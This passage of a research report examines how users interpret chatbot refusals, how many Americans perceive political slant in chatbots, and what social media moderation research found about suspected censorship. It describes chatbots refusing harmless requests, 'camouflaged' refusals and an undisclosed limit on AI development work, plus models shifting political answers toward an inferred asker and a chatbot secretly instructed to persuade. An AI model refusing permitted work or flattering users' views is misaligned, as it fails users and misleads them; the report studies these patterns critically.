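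The same person, who used ChatGPT partly as a spiritual guide, had asked about ritual uses of a prayer. The chatbot replied that it could not break curses, which the user had not asked it to do. The user called such replies insulting and blamed "Western normative frameworks", inferring an ideology in which one culture's idea of normal religion is taken for granted. That could be right even if nobody at OpenAI intended it, since a model can pick up such assumptions from its training text. The system might also have mistaken a question about prayer for a request for supernatural help. We can't tell from the user's account which explanation is correct.

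Another user told a chatbot that a single drink now made him tired, and it replied that it could not give medical advice. He said he no longer felt supported and wondered what "they" would do with the information he had shared. His suspicion was about surveillance, which none of the five explanations in this report's first section fully covers. But he also accepted that companies need safeguards against people who try to manipulate the model. He thought the refusal was meant to be protective but had been applied to the wrong person.

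Not everyone suspected the company. A user who had wanted help during an online quarrel first felt "betrayed", then decided, perhaps correctly, that the chatbot was "just a machine trying to be safe". The user was still disappointed and felt that nobody could help. This fits the results of Zheng and colleagues, whose participants found explained refusals more transparent but nearly as frustrating as unexplained ones.

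One woman said soft refusals could feel gentler to newcomers, but that experienced users learned to recognise the stock phrases within an otherwise friendly reply. She called these refusals "camouflaged" and said they made it harder to work out what was going on. She found hard refusals shaming but preferred them because she could at least tell that something she had said was "tripping the system".

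Her preference complicates the case for gentle wording. In a single exchange, a user may take a redirection for ordinary conversation. Over months, a user who discovers one hidden refusal has reason to look for others, and may begin to suspect replies that involved no restriction. Ready had the same difficulty with Anthropic's undisclosed limit on AI development work. The experiments on wording could not detect this growing suspicion, because participants saw only a handful of prepared replies in one sitting.

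Users also described wordings they would prefer. The woman who disliked camouflage praised the companion app Replika for saying that it was "still learning how to talk about this topic". Another interviewee suggested that a chatbot could say it makes mistakes and does not want the user to get hurt by them. Both wordings place the fault with the system instead of the user. But the Replika wording would mislead users if the company had no plans to let the model discuss the topic.

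Tang and colleagues expect new laws to make refusals more uniform. California's SB 243, signed in October 2025, requires chatbot operators to refer users who express suicidal thoughts to crisis services. Several people in the study already found generic referrals dismissive. Users who see a legally required referral as a sign of corporate indifference may be blaming the company for the legislature's decision.

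### How refusals fare in users' choices

LMArena, a website formerly called Chatbot Arena, offers some evidence of how people react when they have typed the question themselves, which interviews and staged scenarios leave open. Visitors enter a prompt, see replies from two models and vote for the better one or declare a tie. In *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction*, Pasch (2025) analysed 49,938 of these comparisons, using a trained classifier to separate refusals on ethical grounds from those on technical grounds.

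Ordinary replies won 36 percent of their comparisons, technical refusals 16 percent and ethical refusals 8 percent. Ethical refusals won only 4 percent of their comparisons with ordinary replies. Pasch estimated that an ethical refusal lowered the chance of winning by about 37 percentage points and a technical one by 21, after adjusting for the models being compared and for features such as reply length.

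This comparison can't isolate the effect of wording, because the two kinds of refusal answered different questions and the adjustments did not hold the question constant. A typical technical refusal followed a request for the current price of gold, which the competing model might not have known either. The idea that people forgive "I can't" more readily than "I won't" would still fit the preference for Replika's wording. It would also fit reactance, since a technical limit does not look like somebody taking a freedom away.

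The category of ethical refusals also included replies that didn't mention ethics, such as "I'm sorry, I cannot help with that request" in response to a question about hacking. Li and colleagues would count that as a refusal without a reason. The low win rate therefore reflects both a dislike of moralising and a dislike of getting no explanation.

Among the ethical refusals, longer ones won more often. An increase in length of one standard deviation, a measure of how much lengths varied, was associated with a win rate 9 percentage points higher. Refusals closer to the prompt's wording also did slightly better, by 1.6 points per standard deviation. Longer refusals often include reasons or alternatives, so the votes are consistent with the experiments, but Pasch did not measure which of those features people valued.

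The subject of the prompt also mattered. Pasch ran the refused prompts through an OpenAI moderation tool that flags possibly harmful text, and it flagged only 30 percent of those that had drawn an ethical refusal. Refusals won 11 percent of comparisons when the prompt was flagged and 7 percent when it wasn't. Users seem somewhat more willing to accept a refusal when they can see a plausible danger, but even then they seldom prefer it to the alternative.

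*User preferences for large language model refusals* (Kireyev and Vitorino, 2025) used votes from the same site to estimate how refusals affect competition. Companies that keep their models private offered better answers overall but refused more often, which let weaker open-source models compete for risky prompts. A company can therefore lose some users by setting strict rules. It might still accept that loss to protect itself from lawsuits or bad publicity. But a refusal that drives users away is weaker evidence of simple profit-seeking than it may seem to the person who receives it.

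### Has anyone measured the motive users infer?

Most of this research measures whether people liked a refusal. Zheng and colleagues asked ten questions after each reply, none of them about why the rule existed. Nahar and colleagues asked whether the system seemed trustworthy, friendly and competent, among other things, but not why it had refused. The LMArena votes record what users chose but not why, as Pasch acknowledges. The interviews by Tang and colleagues come closest to showing what motives users infer, because users volunteered motives when describing their experiences. However, six people who sought emotional support from chatbots are too few to show which wording leads to which belief, and the researchers did not vary the wording.

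Researchers have also tested only a narrow range of reasons for refusals. *Beyond Compliance* (2026), which concerns AI tools for creative writers, observes that work on explained refusals has concentrated on ethical norms and gaps in a model's training data. That leaves out reasons that matter for users' suspicions, such as legal risk to the company, a government order or a filter the company knows is too broad.

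One recent field experiment measured a related belief, whether users think a chatbot is biased. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026), a chatbot with undisclosed instructions argued against users' opinions on universal basic income whenever the conversation allowed. It barely changed their views, but people in a persuasion group rated the chatbot as more biased and were less willing to keep using it. They were judging what the chatbot said over many conversations, and a refusal gives users much less to judge. Thinking a chatbot is biased is also different from having a view about why its maker would want it to be.

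A direct test would vary only the wording of the refusal while keeping the blocked question the same. Participants would divide 100 points among harm reduction, ideology, corporate self-protection, government pressure and error, according to how likely each seemed as the reason for the refusal. Some questions should be political and others not, since wording that calms people about a chemistry question could look evasive in response to a question about a political candidate. The researchers would also have to know the real cause of each restriction. Otherwise they could learn which wording reduces suspicion, but not whether that suspicion was justified.

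## How many people think chatbots are politically slanted?

Someone who calls a chatbot politically biased may mean that its answers lean to one side, that the company wants them to lean, or that the company uses refusals to protect that side. A person can believe the first without believing the other two. A company can release a model that leans left without wanting it to, and a company that wants a lean can still run a filter that blocks a political question by accident. Researchers have plenty of evidence on whether Americans see a lean, a little on whether they trust the companies, and almost none on what they think political refusals are for.

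About one in five American voters appears to think that AI tools have a liberal bias. That estimate comes from a poll run in about May 2026 with the Rainey Center, a policy organisation. According to *Voters are using AI to fact-check*, roughly half of voters thought AI tools were biased, and 40 percent of those thought the bias was liberal. Results differ when researchers show people answers and ask them to look for a slant.

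### What readers saw in the answers

Perceived slant is the political leaning that readers see in an answer, rather than one measured by other means. In 2025, the political scientists Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall studied it by putting 30 political questions to 24 models from eight companies and showing the replies to 10,007 Americans. Each respondent made 18 evaluations, for a total of 180,126, according to Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025).

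Respondents compared two replies at a time without knowing which models had written them. As Grimmer explained in Fox Business' *AI bias leans left in most instances, study finds*, respondents said whether one reply was more biased, both were biased or neither was, and in which direction. Comparison suits questions such as whether to keep the death penalty, because they have no agreed answer to measure each reply against. Hiding the models' names stopped people from judging a reply by their opinion of Elon Musk or OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman.

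A model from the Chinese company Alibaba recommended abolishing the death penalty, partly because execution allows no second chance. Respondents saw the reply as left-leaning. Harrison (2025), in *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics*, notes that the reply didn't mention victims' families or whether executions deter crime. Respondents may therefore have been reacting to these omissions as well as to the recommendation.

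For 18 of the 30 questions, respondents saw nearly all the models' replies as left-leaning. Republicans saw a left-leaning slant in models from all eight companies and Democrats in models from seven, though Republicans thought it was stronger. Respondents saw four times as much slant in OpenAI's models as in Google's, which they rated close to neutral. They saw the second-largest slant in models from xAI, Musk's company, even though xAI advertises its commitment to unbiased answers.

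The researchers averaged the judgements into a score for each model, where negative numbers mean a slant towards Democrats. OpenAI's o3 scored −0.17. Respondents thought it leaned towards Democrats on 27 topics and saw no slant on the other three. A Gemini 2.5 model scored −0.02. Respondents saw no slant on 21 topics, a Democratic slant on six and a Republican slant on three. An average close to zero can therefore include slants in both directions.

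In *AI's Political Architecture*, Hall describes a second round that covered models released by late summer 2025. This time respondents rated xAI's Grok as the most left-leaning, and Gemini was the only major model they didn't see as noticeably left-leaning. Democrats saw a left-wing slant in three of the five major models. Republicans saw a stronger left-wing slant in every model than Democrats or independents did.

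These results differ from those of Vallone and colleagues' hostile media experiment, in which each camp thought the same news footage favoured the other side. Here, many Democrats saw a slant towards their own party. Partisan loyalty may help explain why Republicans saw a larger slant, but it can't easily explain why the two parties agreed on its direction.

The study can't show how many people ordinarily believe that chatbots are biased. Respondents looked for slant because the survey asked them to, and most of them were reading replies to questions they had not chosen. Someone who asks a chatbot about tariffs for a school assignment may never think about which party the answer favours.

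### How far other tests agree

Tests that don't rely on human readers usually find a lean in the same direction. In *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026), six models took the 62-item Political Compass Test. All six scored left of center, with averages between −1.23 and −0.42 on a scale from −2 to 2. But the answers shifted when the prompt hinted at who was asking. Shifts to the right for a conservative-seeming person were about eight times as large as shifts to the left, and the models that started furthest left moved the most. The default answers may therefore partly reflect an inference that whoever gives a chatbot a political questionnaire leans left.

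This effect is much smaller in real accounts. For the Algorithms+Elections Project's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), 160 ChatGPT users in five states asked questions about the midterm elections from their own accounts, twice with the memory feature on and twice with it off. Two AI judges rated each answer from −3 (favouring Democrats) to +3 (favouring Republicans). With memory on, answers moved towards the user's party by about a tenth of a standard deviation, or roughly a tenth of a point. The effect came mostly from what the answers emphasised, since ChatGPT recommended a candidate outright in only 2 of 576 replies to requests for voting advice.

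A Republican using a personal account may therefore see slightly friendlier answers than the survey respondents did, because the respondents read replies that weren't tailored to any user. Users would seldom notice such a small shift, though, and the results are preliminary.

The instructions that come with a question can change how slanted a chatbot's answers are. *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?* (Schaul, 2026), published by the Washington Post in June 2026, tested the models behind several popular chatbots. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 gave the most skewed answers, while Gemini 3.1 Pro gave both political perspectives 93 percent of the time, according to The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions*. The newspaper had told the models to answer in no more than 30 words. In a rerun described in *Does ChatGPT really have a strong left wing bias*,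 a LessWrong forum post, the share of answers giving only left-leaning arguments fell to 62 percent without the word limit and to 34 percent without any of the newspaper's standing instructions.

A 30-word limit leaves a model little room for a second point of view, so the newspaper's result was probably due in part to brevity. Even so, a third of the rerun's answers without the limit gave only the left-leaning side. There is reasonable evidence that ChatGPT's answers tend to lean left, but how strongly depends on the model, the question and the wording.

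### What a request for neutrality changed

Westwood, Grimmer and Hall also instructed models to take a neutral stance. Respondents saw less slant in these replies and thought they were better. The replies contained more words such as "balance", "complex" and "sides". On the death penalty, a Google model's reply described the question as unsettled and gave strong arguments for both positions.

The instruction reduced the perceived slant most among Republicans, who also became modestly more interested in using the models. Grimmer added that the models could write more neutrally on request but could not judge slant the way human respondents did. This is a problem for bias tests that use AI to grade AI, including some that OpenAI and Anthropic have run on their own models.

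Republican, Democratic and independent respondents all gave their highest ratings to replies with no perceived slant, although Republicans and Democrats each rated replies slanted toward their own party more highly than the other group did. Some of the preference for unslanted replies may be circular, because a reader who likes a reply has less reason to call it slanted.

Accurate information can also look slanted. Westwood, Grimmer and Hall doubted that this explained their results, because members of both parties saw the slant and the questions were chosen to depend on values rather than facts. But Hall acknowledged to Harrison that readers may see a correct statement as partisan, or a false one as neutral. The three planned to test questions with clear factual answers, and Hall thought that even a tone of "I'll just tell you facts" might strike people as biased.

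A company that trained its models only to reduce perceived slant could make them less accurate. Hall gives an example from February 2024, when a user asked Gemini whether Hitler or Musk's memes had done more harm to society. Gemini replied that it was up to each individual to decide. Google quickly fixed the problem, but users could take this kind of hedging for a refusal and suspect that the company is afraid to offend someone. The study tested whether hedged answers look less partisan, but not whether they look evasive.

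### What the polls asked

National polls in 2026 mostly asked about trust. YouGov (2026), The Center Square's *Poll* (2026) and AP-NORC's *State of the Facts 2026* (2026) asked about trust in AI or the information it gives. The Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) also asked about trust in the companies that make AI.

| Poll | Sample | What people rated | Result |
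|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov | 1,099 adult citizens, 31 March to 2 April | "How much do you trust artificial intelligence (AI) to...?", with "Make unbiased decisions" as one item | 32% a great deal or a fair amount; 56% not much or not at all |
| The Center Square | 2,585 respondents, 1 to 4 June | Trust in AI to provide "accurate and unbiased information" about politics and current events | 57% not very much or not at all |
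| AP-NORC | 1,036 adults, 29 July to 10 August | Confidence that information from AI, chatbots or search results is "reliable and factual" | 9% extremely or very confident; 49% not very or not at all confident |
| Gottfried and colleagues | 5,119 adults, 17 to 23 February | Confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly | About 60% not confident |

People distinguish between accuracy and bias when a poll asks about them separately. In the YouGov survey, 47 percent trusted AI at least a fair amount to provide accurate information, compared with 32 percent who trusted it to make unbiased decisions. The Center Square combined the two in one question, so its 57 percent includes people who fear invented facts as well as people who fear propaganda. The YouGov question about bias didn't mention politics, so someone thinking of racial bias in hiring software could have given the same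 answer as someone thinking of elections.

Distrust of AI's accuracy seems to be falling. AP-NORC's *State of the Facts 2024* (2024) found that 64 percent of adults were not confident that information from AI chatbots or search results was reliable and factual, 15 points more than in 2026. Neither poll's question shows whether suspicion of a political slant also fell.

Republicans trust AI at least as much as Democrats do. The Center Square reports that 39 percent of Republicans, 34 percent of Democrats and 28 percent of independents trust AI "a great deal" for political information. Those figures probably also include people who gave a milder positive answer, since 57 percent of all respondents were distrustful. Gottfried and colleagues found that 65 percent of Democrats and 53 percent of Republicans lacked confidence in companies to develop AI responsibly. Two years earlier, the parties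 had barely differed. Axios (2026) reports a similar change in OpenAI's reputation score, which was 1 point higher among Republicans than among Democrats in 2024 and 12 points higher in 2026.

Republicans see more left-wing slant in chatbot answers, but Democrats have less confidence in the companies, so some people who notice a slant probably don't blame the company for it. The comparison is loose because the figures come from different samples and years, and confidence in a company can also depend on jobs, privacy and its relations with the president. Still, it suggests that pollsters can't use distrust of AI companies to measure belief in a political slant, or the other way round.

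A few questions come closer to asking about motives. *How America's AI Trust Issues Could Impact the Midterms* (Johnson, 2026) reports that most voters don't trust AI company leaders to make decisions in society's interest. Voters could give that answer because they suspect greed, recklessness or partisanship. YouGov's *When current AI tools recommend products, do you think they more often* (2026) asked 8,306 adults what AI tools prioritise in shopping recommendations, and no more than 35 percent chose any one answer. That question concerns whose interest an AI's answer serves, but the interest is commercial.

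None of these pollsters asked whether companies intend their chatbots to lean politically, or whether chatbots' refusals serve a political purpose. Even a reliable estimate of how many people think chatbots' answers are slanted would not show how many of them see a refusal as censorship. Pew has asked Americans whether social media companies censor political views, and a pollster could adapt that question to chatbots.

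Many people who call AI biased have probably never asked a chatbot about politics. Only 9 percent of voters in the Rainey Center poll said they had used AI to learn about politics or make a decision as a voter. In other surveys, 8 to 40 percent of adults used AI for election information, depending on the question, according to the Algorithms+Elections Project. Of the voters in the Rainey Center poll who used AI for political information, 59 percent said they trusted what they got. Those who did not use it trusted it much less, and presumably based their opinion on other sources, such as the news or what politicians said.

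### When people hear that a chatbot is against them

Politicians in both parties have questioned whether AI is neutral. In July 2025, President Trump issued an order against "woke AI" in the federal government. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* describes growing concern among Democrats about technology companies that have moved closer to his administration. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) tested how accusations of political bias affect people who hear them just before talking to a chatbot.

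Their experiment was preregistered, meaning they recorded their hypothesis and planned analysis in advance. The participants were 2,144 Americans who held at least one of six beliefs that most academic economists reject, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves or that rent control improves the supply of affordable housing. Each participant exchanged three rounds of messages with ChatGPT, which had instructions to argue for the economists' view without inventing evidence. Participants rated their agreement with the mistaken belief from 0 to 4 before and after the conversation.

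DiGiuseppe and Robison randomly divided participants into four groups. The first saw no warning. The second read that AI systems can have biases that companies try to correct, with no mention of a party. The third read that ChatGPT's training data favoured the opposing side. Republicans in this group read about "left-leaning material" from the mainstream media and universities, and Democrats about "right-leaning material" from cable news and X. The fourth group read a similar warning with details of Sam Altman's politics. Republicans read that he had once compared Trump to Hitler and donated to Democrats, and saw a photograph of him with Nancy Pelosi. Democrats read that he had given $1 million to Trump's inaugural fund, and saw a photograph of him with Trump.

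Without a warning, the conversation reduced agreement with the mistaken belief by an average of 1.20 points, compared with 0.86 points with the strongest warning. The strongest warning therefore made ChatGPT 28 percent less persuasive, with a margin of error from 16 to 40 percent. The warning about training data alone reduced persuasion by 23 percent. The share of people who abandoned the belief entirely dropped from 34.4 percent with no warning to 22.1 percent with the strongest one. A general warning that AI can be biased, which named no party, made almost no difference, so people were evidently reacting to the idea that ChatGPT favoured their opponents.

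The participants who saw the strongest warning wrote more and argued more than the unwarned group, and DiGiuseppe and Robison found little sign that these participants dismissed ChatGPT's points without considering them. Afterward, they were somewhat less willing to use ChatGPT to challenge their opinions again, and their general trust in chatbots fell slightly.

Among people who saw no warning, Republicans were more likely than Democrats to think ChatGPT was biased against their party, though most people had no strong opinion. After either partisan warning, the gap between the parties was no longer statistically significant. A one-paragraph warning had persuaded many Democrats that ChatGPT leaned right. The warnings' effect on persuasion was also similar in both parties, although Republicans had probably heard more about "woke AI" beforehand.

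Every fact about Altman in the warnings was true. Because he has a record with both parties, DiGiuseppe and Robison could write one description that made OpenAI look Democratic and another that made it look Republican. A politician could do the same by mentioning only half of his record, and supporters who checked the claims would find nothing false.

The experiment is only indirect evidence about political elites, because the warnings came from the survey rather than from a named politician. A party leader's accusation might be more convincing to supporters and less so to everyone else. People would also hear it repeatedly, and perhaps hear denials, whereas participants read one message just before one conversation. Still, the results show that such an accusation can make a chatbot less persuasive even when nobody prominent makes it.

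DiGiuseppe and Robison asked participants afterwards which way ChatGPT leaned, but not whether OpenAI wanted it to lean that way. Even the strongest warnings said the bias might be inadvertent. The details about Altman, which hinted at a motive, added little to the effect of the claim about training data, and the difference between the two groups could easily be due to chance. Believing the answers were slanted may have been enough to make these participants resist.

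Nobody in the experiment met a refusal, so applying its results to content restrictions is an extrapolation. An accusation could make a user more inclined to suspect ideology before any refusal occurs. In the invented example of politicians A and B, that starting belief largely determined what a user concluded from a refusal. A politician could therefore change how people interpret refusals without mentioning them.

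### Can answers lean without anyone intending it?

Public accusations of slant often turn into accusations of intent within a few sentences. In Fox News' *Conservatives say AI chatbots being weaponized*, Dan Schneider of the conservative group MRC first says that chatbots rely too heavily on left-wing media, then that AI should not be "a weapon used to advance a narrow political agenda". Heavy reliance on certain sources could produce a slant without any agenda behind it. Westwood, Grimmer and Hall told Fox Business that they had studied how users perceive the models' default slant and had not assessed the companies' motivations.

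Training data is one likely source of the slant. Much of it comes from the internet, and the people who wrote it are not a balanced sample of voters. *The Hidden Bias* (2025) found that all the models it examined fell in the economically left and socially libertarian part of the Political Compass. It attributes this mainly to shared training material, because models with different designs varied so little. Intention would explain the pattern equally well only if rival companies in the United States and China shared a political goal, or at least tolerated the same one.

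Human feedback could add to the lean. If the workers who compare answers late in training tend to choose ones that sound gentle or inclusive, the model may drift towards positions that readers associate with the left, even if nobody asked those workers about politics. Some evidence suggests that this stage of training increases the lean already present in the base model. *On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models* (2025) argues that a left-wing lean inevitably follows from aligning a model with the values developers usually aim for.

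The Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank, disagrees that the lean is inevitable, citing studies in which fairly cheap fine-tuning on politically skewed text moved a model to the left, the centre or the right. The neutrality instruction tested by Westwood, Grimmer and Hall also reduced perceived slant at almost no cost. If a company knows about a lean and could reduce it this easily, a critic can fairly say the company has chosen to keep it.

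A company may accept a political lean in its chatbot without wanting it. It might leave the lean alone because fixing it makes answers vaguer, because it expects a correction to offend other users, or because nobody has made the problem a priority. Some of the best evidence that a model can lean against its maker's wishes comes from companies that market their chatbots to conservatives. In the Washington Post's test, both Grok and Arya, a chatbot from the conservative social media company Gab, skewed left more often than not, though neither company had an obvious reason to want that.

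Companies make choices that affect a model's politics, even when they aren't trying to help a party. In *Are AI chatbots politically biased?* (Hindi, 2026), the information scientist Ceren Budak argues that decisions made while building a chatbot shape its values, and that users would benefit from knowing what the company's values are. A user who suspects that employees' judgements influenced an answer is therefore often right, but concluding that those employees set out to help a party goes beyond the evidence.

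A political slant in a chatbot's answers is also weak evidence that its refusals are slanted, because a separate filter can block a question regardless of what the model would have written. To show that refusals favor one political side, a researcher would need a paired-prompt test in which the chatbot declined one side's requests more often than the other's.

### Outside the United States

Studies in other countries have found similar leans, but they tested models, not public opinion. In Denmark, researchers gave several popular models a questionnaire that the news outlet Altinget had used to match voters with candidates in the 2022 general election. All the models landed at the centre or to the left of it, according to the University of Copenhagen's *Researchers* (2026). *Large Means Left* (Exler, Schutera and colleagues, 2025) used the Wahl-O-Mat, a German tool that compares a person's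 views with party positions, and found that models sided more with left-leaning parties. The lean was stronger in larger models and changed with the language of the conversation, so a bilingual user could see different slants in the same chatbot.

In *Why Do AI Models Tell Left-Wing Voters to Support the Communist Party?*, Miyazaki and Hall (2026) asked five models for voting advice on behalf of 36,300 invented voters in Japan's 2026 lower house election. The voters' policy positions changed the recommendations by 50 to 98 percentage points, while details such as age and sex changed them by 7 points at most. All five models tended to recommend the Japanese Communist Party to voters with left-leaning views. The three companies behind the models have no obvious reason to promote that party, but a voter who saw only the recommendation might suspect that they wanted to.

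American surveys would be a poor guide to what a voter in another country believes. Respondents in the United States describe almost every slant in terms of two parties, whereas a Danish, German or Japanese user might accuse a chatbot of favouring one small party, or of applying American ideas of left and right to local politics. In a country where the government regulates what chatbots may say about politics, users might suspect the government before the company. None of the three studies asked users which of these they believed.

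## What did research on social media moderation find about suspected censorship?

Since 2018, pollsters have asked Americans whether social media companies moderate content for political reasons, but they have yet to ask whether chatbots refuse requests for such reasons. Social media companies moderate content by removing posts, showing them to fewer people or suspending accounts. Like chatbot users, the people affected often learn what happened but not why. Researchers have recorded what these people suspected and, in a few cases, investigated whether they were right.

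### How common the belief is

The Pew Research Center has asked four national samples how likely it is that social media sites "intentionally censor political viewpoints that they find objectionable". The table shows the percentage who thought this very or somewhat likely, as reported in Anderson's *Americans’ Views of Technology Companies* (2024). Each party's figures include independents who lean towards it.

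| | 2018 | 2020 | 2022 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All adults | 72% | 73% | 77% | 83% |
| Republicans | 85% | 90% | 92% | 93% |
| Democrats | 62% | 59% | 66% | 74% |

By 2020, belief in intentional censorship was already so widespread among Republicans that most of the recent rise came from Democrats. Republicans were still more certain in 2024, when 66 percent thought it very likely, compared with 25 percent of Democrats. Among all adults, the share answering "very likely" grew from 35 percent in 2018 to 45 percent in 2024, according to Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 142 Topline* (2024).

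Anderson also reports whether people thought major technology companies favoured liberal or conservative views. Among Republicans, 71 percent said the companies favoured liberals. Among Democrats, 50 percent said the companies treated both sides equally, 25 percent said they favoured conservatives and 22 percent said they favoured liberals. Since 74 percent of Democrats thought censorship likely but only 47 percent saw any favouritism, roughly a quarter of Democrats must have suspected censorship without thinking it favoured one side overall.

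The question also doesn't measure whether people object. Someone who believes that a site bans racist politics, and approves, could truthfully answer "very likely". Pew Research Center's *Most Americans Think Social Media Sites Censor Political Viewpoints* (2020) notes that the parties disagreed about whether sites should flag inaccurate information at all. A Republican and a Democrat could therefore agree that a site restricts a view on purpose but disagree about whether that is censorship or reasonable moderation.

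### How people arrive at an explanation

People whose posts disappear often have very little information about why. In *What Do We Mean When We Talk About Transparency*, Suzor, West and colleagues (2019) analysed 380 reports that users of Facebook, Instagram, Twitter and other sites sent to the advocacy project OnlineCensorship.org between 2015 and 2017. In 108 reports, the user was unsure which content had caused the problem. Only half of the users were confident they understood the platform's decision.

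More than half, 214 users, explained the decision by guessing at the motives of the platform's operators, and 96 suspected political motives. They named many targets of the supposed bias, including conservatives, Bernie Sanders supporters, opponents of vaccination and vegans. These users had chosen to complain to a project about online censorship, so the proportions are weak evidence about social media users in general. West had earlier surveyed 519 people who had experienced moderation for *Censored, Suspended, Shadowbanned* (2018), using the same project's questionnaire, and the two samples may overlap. West argued there that platforms should use moderation to teach users the rules rather than to punish them.

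Some users settled on a motive before they knew what had triggered the penalty. Facebook suspended an Australian page, citing only "malicious or misleading content". The owner could think of two posts that might have caused it, one about authoritarianism in American politics and one about a Chinese plan for a global power grid. Without knowing whether either post was the cause, the owner concluded that the suspension looked like "politically motivated censorship".

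Users also speculated about the moderators, whom they never saw. One conservative blamed young Facebook employees, saying their education had taught them to treat personal offence as real harm. A woman whose posts about men and women's mental health had been removed suspected male moderators who were hostile to feminists. Suzor and colleagues argue that users infer bias more readily because companies hide their moderation teams. Chatbot filters are also hidden, although users may speculate about the programmers instead.

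A few users tried to test their theories. One, the owner of an organic farm shop, had criticised genetically modified ingredients and Hillary Clinton on Twitter. The owner used a browser that hid their location and found tweets that did not appear in an ordinary browser, and suspected that Twitter was censoring for political reasons or to please large companies. Suzor and colleagues could not verify this, but thought that if it was true, Twitter had most likely withheld the tweets in certain countries. The test could at best show that Twitter had restricted something, so the owner was still guessing at the motive.

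Other theories could not be tested. Twitter suspended one user after a discussion of Pizzagate, a debunked story about a child-trafficking ring in a Washington pizza restaurant. The user was pleased, because "the cover-up proves conspiracy". If a user counts any action against a theory as support for it, the company strengthens that user's belief whenever it enforces its rules.

Mayworm, DeVito and colleagues interviewed 24 people, mostly from ethnic, sexual or gender minorities, who had lost posts or accounts in the previous year for reasons they disagreed with. Their paper, *Content Moderation Folk Theories And Perceptions of Platform Spirit*, distinguishes a folk theory about how moderation works from "platform spirit", a user's sense of what a platform is supposed to be for. Someone who joins a site that advertises itself as inclusive, then loses a post about being transgender, may come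 to see the site as hostile. That impression shapes the person's theory about the next removal, which in turn worsens the impression.

Two people in the study explained similar removals differently. Facebook had removed a transgender man's photographs of his chest surgery for "nudity", although its rules expressly allowed such pictures. He attributed this to error, deciding that the automated system could not tell them from other topless photographs. Another participant, who had lost posts about transgender subjects and received racist abuse on Facebook and TikTok, concluded that both sites protected white supremacists. This person's evidence included both the removals and the abuse that the sites had left up. Chatbot users can reason in the same way when a system refuses a harmless question but answers one they find offensive.

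Mayworm and colleagues found that participants generally trusted their folk theories more than the platforms' written rules. Some replaced words they thought would trigger the filter, or asked friends to click on a post so that more people would see it. One participant who asked friends to click got little response and attributed this to suppression, though the friends might have missed the post or not wanted to click on it.

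Users call this suspected suppression shadowbanning, which usually means that a platform shows someone's posts to fewer people without telling them. Nearly one in ten American social media users believe it has happened to them, according to Tech Policy Press' *Shadowbanning*. Twitter and Reddit have defined the word more narrowly, to mean making posts invisible to everyone except their author. A company using that definition can truthfully deny shadowbanning while demoting posts, and a user who learns about the demotion will have good reason to distrust the company's later denials.

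### When opposing sides both feel censored

In June 2022, the US Supreme Court ended the federal right to abortion. Martin Riedl and two colleagues interviewed 19 activists for and against abortion rights about how they thought social media platforms treated their posts. Activists on both sides thought platforms censored them for their beliefs. The researchers call this assumption "ideological suspicion".

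Miller (2024), in *Pro-Abortion, Anti-Abortion Activists Have One Thing in Common*, reports that many opponents of abortion thought social media companies supported abortion rights and pointed to permanent bans of activists, particularly on TikTok. They often took a sudden drop in likes and comments as a sign that a platform had acted against them. Supporters of abortion rights said platforms obstructed their ads but let the other side advertise freely. Many thought shadowbanning got worse after the court's draft decision leaked to the press.

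The pattern resembles the hostile media effect, but the activists had not all seen the same material. Each knew much more about what had happened to their own posts than about what had happened to their opponents'. An activist who had lost an advertisement would notice the opposing advertisements that still ran, but would never see the ones the platform had rejected.

Both groups also assumed that any visibility one side gained, the other lost. On that assumption, they could not both be right about the same platform. But a company that wanted to avoid controversy might demote posts about abortion from either side. Activists in both camps would then be right that expressing their views on abortion had reduced their audience, and wrong only in thinking that the company favored the other side. A chatbot that avoids a subject altogether could prompt the same accusations from both sides.

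The interviews by Riedl and colleagues show that a sincere complaint of censorship, even a detailed one, is poor evidence of which side a company favours. The researchers did not investigate whether platforms had demoted anyone's posts, and a sample of 19 activists who cared intensely about the subject can't show how common such suspicions are.

### Were the suspicions right?

People can correctly notice that a platform removes their group's posts more often but misjudge the reason. In *Disproportionate Removals and Differing Content Moderation Experiences*, Haimson, Delmonaco and colleagues studied how often removals happen and why as separate questions. They first asked 909 Americans whether a site had removed their content or account in the past year for reasons they disagreed with. Twenty-nine percent said they had lost content this way, and 12 percent said they had lost an account.

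| Group | Lost content | Lost an account |
|---|---|---|
| Very liberal | 30% | 7% |
| Liberal | 30% | 13% |
| Moderate | 25% | 10% |
| Conservative | 34% | 21% |
| Very conservative | 34% | 14% |
| Transgender | 46% | 19% |
| Cisgender | 26% | 10% |

After adjusting for age, race, income and other characteristics, the researchers found that conservatives were more likely than moderates to report losing content or an account. Transgender people were more likely than others to report both kinds of loss, by a wider margin. Black participants reported more account removals than white participants, 16 percent against 10 percent, but the difference in content removals was not statistically significant. The very conservative group had only 29 members, too few to show a clear difference from moderates.

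In a second survey, Haimson and colleagues analysed what 207 conservative, transgender or Black people said sites had removed. Of the 70 conservatives, 14 described content that the researchers considered clearly false, compared with 2 of the 66 transgender participants and 3 of the 100 Black participants. Sites had removed posts as "adult" from 14 transgender participants but only 2 conservatives, although the posts followed the rules as far as the researchers could tell. Black participants were more likely to have had posts about racism or racial justice removed.

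By this account, platforms mostly applied their rules correctly to conservatives and often misapplied them to transgender and Black users. The evidence for that difference is weaker than the evidence that removals were unequal. Haimson and colleagues never saw the removed posts and relied on users' descriptions. The researchers, who disclosed that they were all politically liberal, decided which posts were false or hateful. They also recruited extra participants from minorities, and extra conservatives after early results suggested that conservatives lost more content, so the percentages don't describe the American public.

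One conservative in the study wrote on Facebook that he hated LGBT people. Facebook removed the post as hate speech and banned him for 30 days, and he replied that it "was just truth". Facebook had enforced its published rule as written, so there was no hidden motive to discover. He objected to the moral outlook behind the rule. Someone in his position is correct to say that the company's values led to the removal, and the company doesn't address that complaint by proving it enforced the rule consistently.

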